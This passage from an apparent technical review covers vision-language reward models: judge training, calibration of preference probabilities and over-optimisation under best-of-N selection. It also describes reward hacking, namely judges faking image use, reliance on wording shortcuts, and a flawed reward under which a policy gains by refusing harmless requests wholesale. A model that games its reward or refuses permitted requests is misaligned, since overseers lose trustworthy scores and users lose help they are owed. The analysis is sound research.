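2. List the claims that each answer makes.
3. Mark each claim as consistent or inconsistent with the description.
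4. Compare the answers on the criteria for the task.
5. Give each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

For the parked motorcycle, the judge should first write that nobody is riding it, then mark "the rider is a woman" as inconsistent. Describing the image first is meant to help because models seem to attend less to an image as they write more text.

The judge first learns from example judgements in this format. Reinforcement learning follows, in which it writes 32 judgements for each pair and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for one judgement is

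$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{cons}}$$

The format term is at most 0.2, and the other two are each 0 or 1. The judge gets a point for correctness if the preferred answer has the higher score.

For the consistency term, the training program swaps the order of the two answers and exchanges their names in steps 1 to 3. It then deletes the comparison and the scores and has the judge write them again. The judge gets the point if it still prefers the same answer. Before Kumar and colleagues added this reward, the judge chose the first answer about twice as often as the second. Afterwards, it chose them nearly equally often.

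This reward tests whether the judge's preference depends on the order of the answers, not whether the judge used the image. A judge that always chose the longer answer would get the full consistency reward. An invented description could also pass, because swapping the answers doesn't change its content. Kumar and colleagues call this possibility "consistency theater" and do not rule it out. They expect the correctness reward to discourage it, but that works only on training pairs where the judge can't identify the better answer from the wording alone.

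### MJ1's results and its check on image use

MJ1 averaged 77.0 percent on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 76.3 for Gemini 3 Pro and 58.5 for the model it started from. The lead over Gemini is too small to mean much, and MJ1 scored lower than Gemini on the reasoning task (76.4 percent compared with 79.5) and on tasks that mix text and generated images.

MJ1 still improved on its starting model by 19 points on reasoning, but little of this gain came from the five steps alone. When Kumar and colleagues gave the untrained model the same instructions, its accuracy rose from 53.4 to 55.1 percent on 500 reasoning pairs and from 62.4 to 66.2 percent on image editing. Most of the gain must come from training, which used 70,000 labelled pairs, including 20,000 from RLAIF-V. The published results do not show how much of the gain depends on the consistency reward.

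The test with wrong and blank images also used the untrained model. Its accuracy fell close to chance without the right image, but this does not show that the trained judge kept using images. Training could have taught MJ1 new shortcuts, so running the same test on the final model would be more informative.

A change in verdicts would not be enough to show that a judge uses the information in an image. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), 13 judges labelled sentences with and without an image. Adding a matching image changed 15.9 percent of the labels, and adding a misleading one changed 14.7 percent. Agreement with the human majority stayed between 53.7 and 54.7 percent in all three conditions. Because an image can change a judge's labels without informing them, the fall in accuracy in the test by Kumar and colleagues is more convincing than the change in verdicts.

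A judge's accuracy also depends on what it writes before scoring. Zou and colleagues compared several kinds of notes without training the judge. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o's accuracy was 66.5 percent with the ordinary prompt and 65.8 percent when it captioned the image first. Accuracy rose to 75.8 percent when GPT-4o corrected the claims in both candidate answers, merged them into one reference, and compared each answer with that reference.

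A caption often leaves out the detail the answers disagree on, whereas a corrected answer has to address it. MJ1 describes the image with both answers in its input, which may help, but the format doesn't guarantee that the description covers every disputed claim. When the less informative answer was the right choice, correcting the answers first raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.3 to 45.3 percent, but this was still below chance.

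### Cost, labels and remaining shortcuts

| Method | Cost | Labels | Shortcuts left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-aware reweighting | A second model during training, nothing extra in use | An existing set of preference pairs | Shortcuts the text-only model does not learn, and patterns in the images themselves |
| One-fact pairs | Very little training, one pass through the model per answer in use | Accurate captions, plus a labelled benchmark to choose the layer | Length, unlikely word combinations and traces of editing |
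| MJ1 | Reinforcement learning, and a long written judgement for every pair in use | 70,000 labelled pairs and example judgements | Any preference that does not depend on order, including length, and invented descriptions |

Differences in computation matter most when a reward model has to score many answers. A linear head can score 16 candidates in 16 passes without generating any text, while MJ1 compares two answers at a time and can write thousands of tokens for each comparison. The extra computation may be worth it for difficult cases. The 32-billion-parameter head averaged 59.9 percent on Multimodal RewardBench 2, well below MJ1. The model it was built on scored 64.6 percent when prompted to write a verdict, so the linear score does not capture everything that model can detect.

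Reweighting is harder to compare with the other two methods because Li, Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs from VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V instead of these benchmarks. It is the easiest to adopt for a developer who already has human comparisons, since it needs no new labels and doesn't slow the finished reward model. One-fact pairs could also make reweighting safer. Their labels are usually right and their wording gives few clues about which response is better, so a high text-only loss would be more likely to mean that the image matters and less likely to come from a labeling mistake.

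## Whether the preference probabilities are calibrated

A reward model that usually picks the more accurate answer can still greatly overstate the probability that its choice is preferred. This matters wherever developers rely on the size of the reward gap, as in LLaVA-RLHF, which combines the learned score with fixed rules for correctness and length. A gap of 2 should mean an 88 percent chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. If the model's gaps are twice as large as they should be, the real chance is 73 percent, and the learned score outweighs the fixed rules too easily.

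### What calibration means for two answers

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a probability $p$ of beating answer B. The model is calibrated if, for every value of $p$,

$$P(\text{annotator prefers A} \mid \text{model gives } p) = p$$

So among all the pairs where it gives A an 80 percent chance, annotators should prefer A 80 percent of the time.

Accuracy does not guarantee calibrated probabilities, because accuracy depends only on which response has the higher score. Multiplying every score by 10 would leave the rankings unchanged but raise a confidence of 60 percent to 98 percent.

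If 75 of 100 annotators would prefer response A, the ideal probability is 75 percent, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$. A model with a gap of 3 also picks A, so it is just as accurate. But its probability of 95 percent implies that one annotator in 20 would disagree, when one in four would.

Calibration is averaged over many pairs, so a calibrated model can still give the wrong probability for individual pairs. For example, a model that always gave its preferred answer a 75 percent probability would be calibrated if annotators unanimously agreed with half of its choices and split evenly on the other half. Detecting these errors requires several labels per pair.

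The probabilities also describe which answer annotators choose, which may not be the more accurate one. In the earlier example of annotators who miss one false claim in five, 35 percent choose the less accurate answer because it is more helpful. A model calibrated to their labels should assign the more accurate answer a probability of only 65 percent, even though that answer certainly contains fewer false claims.

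*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition of calibration to rankings of more than two items. It proves that a model with calibrated probabilities for whole rankings is also calibrated for pairs, but that the reverse doesn't always hold. In one counterexample, all six orders of three items are equally likely, but a model gives two opposite orders a probability of 1/3 each and the other four 1/12 each. The model is wrong about every order but correctly gives 50 percent for every pair. A developer who has checked calibration only on pairs therefore can't assume that the model's probability that a given candidate is the best of 16 is right.

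### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

To measure calibration, developers sort test pairs into groups with similar confidence, where confidence is the probability the model gives to the answer it predicts will win. If group $B_m$ contains $|B_m|$ of the $n$ pairs, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

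where acc is the share of correct predictions in the group and conf is the average confidence. Here is the calculation for an invented test of 1,000 pairs.

| Pairs | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.051 |

The error is 0.089, and more than half of it comes from the most confident predictions.

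Even a perfectly calibrated model would rarely have a calibration error of zero, because accuracy in each group varies by chance. With these group sizes and confidences, chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.016. With 100 pairs instead of 1,000, the average would be about 0.05, so a small test can make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated.

The result also depends on how the predictions are grouped. Overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same group can cancel out, and a group with few pairs gives a noisy estimate. *MVC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of calibration in medical vision-language models, also uses a version of the measure that puts the same number of predictions in each group.

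The Brier score needs no groups. If $z_i$ is 1 when the annotator prefers answer A in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, it is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - z_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A model that gives 50 percent to every pair scores 0.25, even though its calibration error can be zero, because the Brier score penalises uninformative probabilities as well as miscalibrated ones. The model in the table scores 0.224. It would score 0.212 if its confidence matched its accuracy in every group, so only 0.012 of its score comes from miscalibration. The rest reflects how poorly it separates easy pairs from hard ones and winners from losers.

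### Why stored pairs give a false result

Preference datasets usually list the winner first. Yasunaga and colleagues, for example, store every item in Multimodal RewardBench as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. If a developer compares the predicted probability that the first answer wins with how often it did win, the observed frequency is 100 percent at every predicted probability.

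The calibration error then equals the average of $1-p$, which rewards overconfidence. For the 1,000 pairs above, this faulty calculation gives 0.382 instead of 0.089. If the model kept the same rankings but became nearly 100 percent confident on every pair, the faulty figure would fall to 0.324, while the true error would rise to 0.324.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes two ways to fix the calculation. A developer can use the model's confidence in the answer it predicts will win, as in the table, and count how often that prediction is right. Or they can add a copy of each pair with the answers swapped and the label reversed. If the model gives the first answer in the original pair a 95 percent chance of winning, it gives the first answer in the copy a 5 percent chance.

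Both repairs give the same overall error, but adding a flipped copy of each pair shows the full range of probabilities from 0 to 1. On a plot of observed frequency against predicted probability, the curve is then symmetric around 50 percent, and an overconfident model's curve is flatter than the diagonal. An even number of equal-width groups is safer, because an odd number creates a middle group that straddles 50 percent and contains both copies of the same pair, whose errors cancel out. The copies add no new evidence, so developers should base margins of error on the original number of pairs.

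### What makes a reward model overconfident

Training on a single label per comparison is one cause of overconfidence. The loss keeps falling as the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows, even if one annotator in four would have disagreed with the label.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) addresses a similar problem in models that score steps of reasoning. Developers estimate a step's chance of leading to a correct answer by sampling several continuations and counting the successes. Three successes in four attempts and 75 in 100 both give 75 percent, but the second estimate is much more reliable. The paper's model, BetaPRM, trains on the counts and predicts both a probability and how tightly the evidence should cluster around it. The same approach could work with counts of annotators' votes.

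Overtraining should make calibration worse. Once a model ranks nearly all of its training pairs correctly, it can still lower the loss by widening the gap between the two scores in each pair. Its accuracy on held-out pairs may then stay flat while its confidence keeps rising, so a developer who watches only accuracy would have no reason to stop training.

Wrong training labels can reduce calibration error. Shen and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the training labels in datasets of text comparisons. On one of these, UltraFeedback, reward models kept at least 93 percent of their accuracy, and their probabilities moved towards 50 percent. The calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 because the original model had been overconfident.

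Deliberately adding noise to the training labels would still be a poor remedy. If 95 percent of annotators prefer A and a developer flips 30 percent of the labels, only 68 percent of the labels favour A. A model that learned this probability would be too uncertain about easy pairs. Wrong labels in the test set, by contrast, lower the measured accuracy and make a confident model look more overconfident than it is.

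Calibration error can be much larger on a new dataset. The reward model that Li, Wen and colleagues trained on POVID ranked only 47.8 percent of RLHF-V pairs correctly. If its average confidence on those pairs were 95 percent, its calibration error would be at least 0.47.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every reward gap by the same number, $T$:

$$p_T = \sigma(\Delta / T)$$

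A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence. For instance, a gap of 3 gives a probability of 0.95, but with $T = 2$ the gap becomes 1.5 and the probability falls to 0.82.

To choose the temperature, a developer freezes the reward model and computes its gaps on labelled pairs that were not used in training. The developer picks the $T$ with the lowest average Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs, then measures calibration on a further set. In the example with 1,000 pairs, a temperature of 2 is close to optimal. It changes the three confidence levels to 0.55, 0.67 and 0.81 and lowers the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.032. Accuracy stays at 67.6 percent.

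*WildReward* (2026) uses a similar method called Platt scaling, which multiplies the gap by one constant and adds another before applying the logistic function. The paper fits the two constants for a text reward model on half of the RM-Bench benchmark and reports a calibration error of 2.76 percent on the other half. This is a very good result, but because both halves came from the same benchmark, it does not show how well the correction would work on data from other sources. Also, unless the added constant is zero, the probabilities for A and B do not add up to 100 percent when a developer swaps the answers and applies the same formula.

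Temperature scaling cannot correct a wrong ranking. If the model scores a false answer 3 points above a true one, a temperature of 2 lowers the predicted probability that the false answer is preferred from 95 to 82 percent, but the false answer still scores higher. Best-of-N selection would therefore choose the same answers with or without scaling.

Temperature scaling also cannot remove a text-only shortcut. In the earlier example, a reward model was right on 90 percent of 60 pairs where the wording pointed to the better answer, and on 50 percent of 40 pairs where it pointed to the worse one. Suppose the model is 74 percent confident on all 100 pairs. Its overall accuracy is also 74 percent, so its overall calibration error is zero. But it is underconfident by 16 points on the first group and overconfident by 24 on the second. Any single temperature would move its confidence on both groups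 in the same direction, so it could not correct both.

Fitting a separate temperature for each group of pairs could help if the developer can tell which group a new pair belongs to. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) learns a temperature for each group of values that may lie behind a preference. For a reward model with images, a developer could instead fit one temperature for pairs where a text-only model agrees with the reward model and another for pairs where it disagrees.

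If a reward model relies on a shortcut, fitting a temperature can also make its calibration worse than using no temperature at all. The POVID model ranked every held-out POVID pair correctly, so fitting a temperature on those pairs would push the temperature towards zero and the model's confidence towards 100 percent. The model would then appear perfectly calibrated on POVID but be very poorly calibrated on RLHF-V.

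### Correcting for length

A length correction can change which answer wins. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the answers in tokens, a developer can fit

$$p = \sigma\big(a\Delta - c(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

on labelled pairs outside the training set. The constant $a$ does the work of a temperature, and a positive $c$ means that the reward model gives longer answers too much credit. With $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.004$, a gap of 1 in favour of an answer that is 150 tokens longer becomes a slight preference for the shorter one. The longer answer's probability falls from 73 to 48 percent.

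The labels determine the size of this correction, unlike the fixed length penalties in LLaVA-RLHF, so it could leave the score unchanged if longer answers deserve the scores they get. But the right correction depends on the data. Preferred answers are usually longer in RLHF-V and shorter in POVID, so a correction fitted on one dataset could make the probabilities worse on the other.

### Ensembles and probability bounds

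A single probability does not show whether the model has learned that people disagree about a pair or has too little relevant training data to judge it. An ensemble of several reward models, or of several small networks on top of one language model, can help distinguish the two cases. Its members start from different random values and score the same answer. If their scores differ widely, the training data has not determined the score.

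*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of these methods for text reward models, turns the spread into bounds. If $r$ is the average score of an answer and $u$ is the standard deviation across the ensemble, its score has the range $r \pm \beta u$, where $\beta$ sets the width. The upper bound on the probability that A wins uses A's highest plausible score and B's lowest:

$$\bar p = \sigma\big((r_A + \beta u_A) - (r_B - \beta u_B)\big)$$

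The lower bound reverses the signs of the two $\beta u$ terms. Suppose A scores $2.0 \pm 0.4$ and B scores $0.8 \pm 0.5$. The central probability is 0.77, and the bounds are 0.57 and 0.89. Since the two score ranges do not overlap, *RewardUQ* would count this as a confident prediction.

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to every score, so two ensemble members could give the same score differences but very different scores. The ensemble would then look uncertain even though its members predict the same preferences. *RewardUQ* discourages this by adding a penalty that keeps scores centred around zero. Measuring the spread of the score differences, rather than of the scores, would also avoid the problem.

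The study compared two kinds of ensemble with two other methods. One randomly switches off parts of a single model and measures how much its score changes. The other estimates the uncertainty in a linear layer's weights given the training pairs, so it gives wide bounds to answers whose features are unusual in that data.

All four methods had a calibration error below 0.1 on the RewardBench benchmark, in tests with language models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. The researchers had chosen settings that kept the error below 0.05 on UltraFeedback's validation pairs. No method was consistently best. The starting model made a large difference, especially for methods that keep the language model frozen, which did better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. Gains from larger models tapered off, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

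The error of the bounds was below 0.01, but a low error is easier to achieve for bounds because the measure penalises them only when the observed frequency falls outside them. Bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would get a perfect score, so *RewardUQ* also counts how many correct and incorrect predictions are confident.

Ensembles are also less reliable for judging factual accuracy when their members make the same errors. If every member trains on POVID, all of them can learn to penalise irrelevant description, and they will agree even when this leads to the wrong answer. Members that share a frozen image encoder will also miss the same details. Narrow bounds show that the members agree, which is only weak evidence that their judgments are based on the image.

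Another approach has one model predict a distribution of scores. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives a probability to each rating on a fixed scale, and the chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that A's rating is higher. It can represent divided opinion by giving probability to both a high and a low rating. But ratings can tie. If both answers are equally likely to be rated 6 or 7, each wins 25 percent of the time and they tie the other 50 percent. Developers have to decide how to divide the ties before they compare these probabilities with people's choices.

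### Calibration and accuracy in text models

Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of existing reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four text answers. They converted the four scores to probabilities with the generalised Bradley-Terry formula, $e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though not always.

The link between confidence and correctness was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following exact instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide in mathematics because a small error can make an answer entirely wrong. The same may be true of many factual claims about images, such as the number of oysters on a plate.

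Judges that write a verdict can be much worse calibrated than these results suggest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested a text judge on 490 pairs. The judge's next-token probabilities for its verdict were overconfident. In the group where they gave answer A an average probability of 98 percent, A won only 61 percent of the time. When the judge was asked to write down a probability instead, the highest group averaged 88 percent and A won 76 percent of the time. The calibration error, averaged with equal weight over five groups, fell from 0.27 to 0.12.

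The written probabilities were still unreliable in the middle of the range. Answers whose written probabilities averaged 69 percent won only 46 percent of the time, less often than answers whose probabilities averaged 43 percent.

### Measurements on vision-language models

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of pairwise calibration for a vision-language reward model that scores text answers, or a comparison of calibration with and without captions, or between familiar and new images. Sun and colleagues report their reward model's accuracy but not its average confidence, and the benchmarks discussed earlier also report accuracy.

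The closest evidence comes from *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model based on InternVL3-8B to predict whether a partly finished solution to a visual problem would lead to a correct answer. On held-out problems from MathV360K, a dataset used in training, the prediction errors were centred around zero, with some spread. The errors were substantially larger on Geometry3K, which was left out of training.

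This fits the expectation that probabilities become less reliable on unfamiliar data. But the model predicts whether reasoning steps succeed, and its errors on individual problems are not calibration error, which is measured over groups.

Qiao and colleagues also found that predictions were too high when a weaker model had to finish the solution. The training labels gave one model's success rate, and the weaker model succeeded less often from the same point. The overestimate was larger on an unfamiliar dataset. This problem does not carry over directly to comparing two finished answers, because no model has to continue them. Their remedy, an ensemble that gives more weight to lower predictions, is also less useful for pairs, because the reward gap does not change if both scores fall by the same amount.

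Other papers use "calibration" for different things, which makes this evidence easy to overestimate:

- *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the term for training a model's probability of answering "yes" with the Bradley-Terry loss. This preserved more of the model's visual reasoning but predicted preferences less well than an ordinary scoring layer.
- *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses it for adjusting the scores of reasoning steps according to visual evidence.
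- In *InfAlign* (2024), a text reward model is calibrated if an answer's score matches its rank among answers to the same prompt. An answer with a score of 0.8 should beat 80 percent of them, whether or not people would agree.
- *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) does address a judge's confidence, by combining several judging prompts with weights that depend on the image. But its judges assess generated pictures, not text answers about a picture.

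Vision-language reward models use the same loss as text reward models and similar language models, so the text results suggest that they are often overconfident too, especially on new datasets. The size of the error is much harder to guess, because text models do not have to deal with blurred signs or objects too small for an image encoder to resolve.

Captions could make the preference probabilities better or worse calibrated. When a caption contradicts a false claim, a larger reward gap is justified. When the captions do not mention the disputed detail, the model should be about as uncertain as it would be from the image alone. But if it has learned that details missing from captions are usually false, it may reject a true one with high confidence. Averaging calibration over both kinds of pair could hide this overconfidence.

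### The policy's confidence in its own answer

A vision-language model can also state how confident it is that its own answer is correct, and the calibration of that confidence is separate from the calibration of preference probabilities. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trained models to give one confidence for what they saw and another for their reasoning, then combined the two with a harmonic mean. This mean is closer to the lower value, so 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45. The method reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's average calibration error over 13 benchmarks from 0.421 to 0.098, compared with 0.167 for the strongest competing method.

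These figures don't measure whether a reward model's preference probabilities are calibrated. If both answers are wrong, the policy should assign low confidence to each, but a reward model can assign a 95 percent probability that people will prefer the one with fewer false claims. If both are correct and equally helpful, the policy should assign high confidence to each, and the reward model should give a preference probability of 50 percent.

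In *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) trained policies to state lower confidence when noise or other damage made an image harder to read. A developer could test a reward model by damaging the images in preference pairs in the same way. The reward gap should shrink when the disputed detail becomes unreadable. If it does not, the model is probably judging by the wording or by captions.

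### How to check a fact-aware reward model

The missing measurements would not require a new method. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. **Collect several labels.** Have at least five people judge each pair independently, first on false claims and then, if those are tied, on helpfulness. Record which question decided each label.
2. **Use two image sources.** Take some pairs from the source of the training images and some from a source that differs in kind, such as diagrams or photographs of documents. Use answers from the same policies in both, so that only the images change.
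3. **Compute the probabilities.** Run the model on every pair, add the flipped copies, and compare each probability with the individual labels.
4. **Draw four curves.** Plot factual and helpfulness decisions separately for familiar and new images. Give the accuracy, calibration error and Brier score for each.
5. **Fit the temperature on familiar images only.** Use half of them for fitting and the other half for testing, then apply the same temperature to the new images without refitting it.
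6. **Repeat the test without captions.** Use a reward model trained without them, since removing captions from one that expects them would change its input in an unfamiliar way. Report pairs where the captions settle the disputed claim separately from the rest.

Individual labels matter in the third step because a majority vote exaggerates agreement. If each annotator has a 75 percent chance of preferring A, a majority of five will prefer A 90 percent of the time. A model that correctly predicts 75 percent would look underconfident when scored against the majority label. Benchmarks that discard pairs that annotators disagree on have a similar bias.

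The separate curves can reveal errors that cancel out in the average. For instance, a model trained mostly on pairs tied on factual accuracy might be underconfident about helpfulness and overconfident about facts. Splitting the factual pairs further by whether a text-only model ranks them correctly would show whether misleading wording causes the overconfidence.

The main obstacle to checking calibration is the amount of data required. With one label per pair, a group needs about 300 pairs to estimate a frequency near 75 percent to within 5 points. Five groups on each of four curves would take 6,000 pairs. Collecting five labels for each pair, at the 30 cents per comparison that LLaVA-RLHF paid, would cost $9,000, three times the cost of its training comparisons.

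A much easier check, which needs no new labels, is to compare average confidence with accuracy, since the two must match in a calibrated model. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model was right on 65 percent of 500 validation pairs. An average confidence above about 70 percent on those pairs would have been good evidence of overconfidence.

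## What happens when answers are optimised against the score

Best-of-N selection and policy training both search for answers with high scores. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a wider search is more likely to turn up an overrated one. A reward model that makes few mistakes on ordinary pairs can therefore do badly when it is used to select answers or train a policy.

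### Why over-scored answers win

In the parked motorcycle example, the reward model gave 2.0 to "nobody is riding it" and 0.8 to "the rider is a woman". Suppose that 60 percent of the policy's answers are accurate and score 2.0, while 35 percent are false and score 0.8. The other 5 percent describe an imaginary rider in such fluent detail that they score 2.5. Given one accurate and one false answer, the reward model scores the accurate one higher 87.5 percent of the time, which is about as accurate as the RLHF-V model was on held-out pairs from its own dataset.

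In best-of-N selection, an over-scored answer wins if at least one of the N candidates is over-scored, which has probability $1 - 0.95^N$. An accurate answer wins if no candidate is over-scored and at least one is accurate, which has probability $0.95^N - 0.35^N$.

| N | Average score of winner | Over-scored answer wins | Accurate answer wins | Accurate answer wins if only 1% are over-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
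| 1 | 1.61 | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 2.07 | 19% | 80% | 94% |
| 16 | 2.28 | 56% | 44% | 85% |
| 64 | 2.48 | 96% | 4% | 53% |

As answers are optimised against the score, the score keeps rising, but accuracy rises and then collapses, which is known as over-optimisation. In the last column, the reward model ranks 97.5 percent of pairs correctly, yet nearly half of the answers it scores highest out of 64 are false.

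Errors in the score do not always cause such a decline, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Random noise, for example, is fairly harmless. If a score is the true quality $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, and $X$ is also normally distributed, then the share of a winner's apparent advantage that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

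If the noise varies as much as the quality, half of the advantage is real. The winner is worse than its score suggests, but a larger N still improves it. Quality falls only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores, as they are in the example.

### Measurements on text models

The formula for noise comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the standard study of this effect. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of text answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

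The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N selection, it followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Between those two values, $d$ rises only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the decline is much more gradual than in the motorcycle example. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance.

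Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much it helps to add comparisons. They trained text reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and chose the best N for each, up to 8,192. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 12 percent. A formula based on $\log M$ fits nearly as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth is clearly slow. The pattern held when random noise flipped a third of the labels.

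### Selecting the best of 64 answers about images

Li, Wen and colleagues tested their reward models by having them choose among 64 answers that InternVL2-8B generated for each question. GPT-4o graded the chosen answers on three benchmarks. MM-Vet tests skills such as recognising objects, reading text and using outside knowledge, and LLaVA-Bench tests helpfulness. MMHal-V is a version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge is also given the image.

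| Training data | Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | Standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback | Reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID | Standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID | Reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | Standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V | Reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

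Generating 64 answers and keeping the one that the standard RLHF-V model scored highest gave a worse MM-Vet result than no selection, but a better hallucination score. The model may have given higher scores to answers that make fewer specific claims. Such answers would lose points when a question asks for a specific fact.

Reweighting improved all nine results, but some of the gains are tiny. The rise from 3.70 to 3.74 on MMHal-V is about four points in total over 96 questions, so a single answer could account for it.

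Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs predicted these results poorly. The standard POVID model was much less accurate on the other datasets than the RLHF-V model, yet using it raised MM-Vet scores, while using the RLHF-V model lowered them. Li, Wei and colleagues did find that judges with higher VL-RewardBench scores were better at best-of-N selection, but they tested generative judges on MMMU-Pro, a test of academic reasoning.

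### What GPT-4o's grades can establish

Using the same judge for every row makes the comparisons fairer, since a judge that is generally too strict or too lenient affects all of them. But a judge can share specific errors with a reward model. If both favour confident, informative answers, selection will pick more of those answers and the judge will record an improvement, whether or not they are more accurate. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4o has this preference when it compares answers.

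The VLFeedback results need particular caution because GPT-4V, which labelled that dataset, is closely related to the judge. The lead of the VLFeedback reward models over the POVID and RLHF-V models may come partly from preferences that GPT-4V and the judge share. This objection applies less to the gain from reweighting, because both versions were trained on the same labels. Still, people would have to check the selected answers against the images to establish that the answers became more accurate.

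### How results change as N grows

Li, Wen and colleagues also plotted the results for smaller N and report that the reweighted models improved more steadily and resisted over-optimisation better. Each point averages the grade of the highest-scoring answer in every possible group of N answers from the same 64. The highest-scoring answer of all 64 is selected in every group that includes it, which is $N/64$ of the groups. Its grade therefore has half the weight in the average at N = 32 and all of it at N = 64. A dip at the end of a curve thus depends on a single answer per question, and a fresh set of 64 might not show it.

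Nobody seems to have fitted the curves of Gao and colleagues to a vision-language reward model that scores text answers. Smaller tests mostly show improvement. In *ViLBench* (2025), reward models helped on all five benchmarks, and more so as N grew, but they helped less with visual perception than with formal reasoning. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) found that accuracy generally rose up to N = 8, with small dips, but was only modestly higher than when choosing the most common answer. The M-HalDetect classifier still reduced hallucination at N = 64.

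The most controlled test involves robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a policy propose up to 75 short movement sequences and used a simulator to choose among them. They added known errors to the simulator, such as random noise of about 10 centimetres in predicted object positions, then rescored the chosen movements without the errors.

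Over-optimisation can worsen results on some tasks while the average improves. In a task with a frying pan, the predicted reward rose from 0.119 to 0.196 between N = 5 and N = 75, while the true reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Across all 60 tasks, however, selection with the faulty simulator raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8 percent at N = 1 to 47.0 percent at N = 75. An accurate simulator raised it to 49.8 percent.

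### From selecting answers to training the policy

A reward model that selects answers well may still train a policy poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse than a less accurate one in policy training. Training also depends on how far apart the rewards are, and a model can rank answers perfectly but score them too close together for the policy to learn quickly. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), generative reward models that reason before judging an answer did better on validation tests, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when policies were trained against them.

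*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what vision-language policies learn from flawed rewards. Its rewards are automatic rules rather than models fitted to human comparisons, so their flaws are easy to find. In the main task, the policy receives an image and a request, which it should answer if harmless and refuse if risky.

The first reward considers only whether the policy refused. On a risky request, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. On a harmless one, answering earns 1.5 and refusing loses 1.5. If the policy cannot tell which kind a request is, and the chance that it is risky is $p$, refusing earns

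$$3p - 1.5(1-p)$$

and answering earns the negative of this. Refusing is therefore better whenever $p$ is above one third. In the main training set, 36 percent of requests were risky, so a policy that refused everything would earn more than one that answered everything.

The second reward reduces the points for refusing or answering and gives up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer. A blanket refusal of a harmless request misses most of the points for matching words. The third reward is fact-aware only in the sense that its input also includes a list of about 19 things visible in the image, which another model wrote in advance. It gives points for mentioning them and deducts points for words that are in neither the list nor the reference answer.

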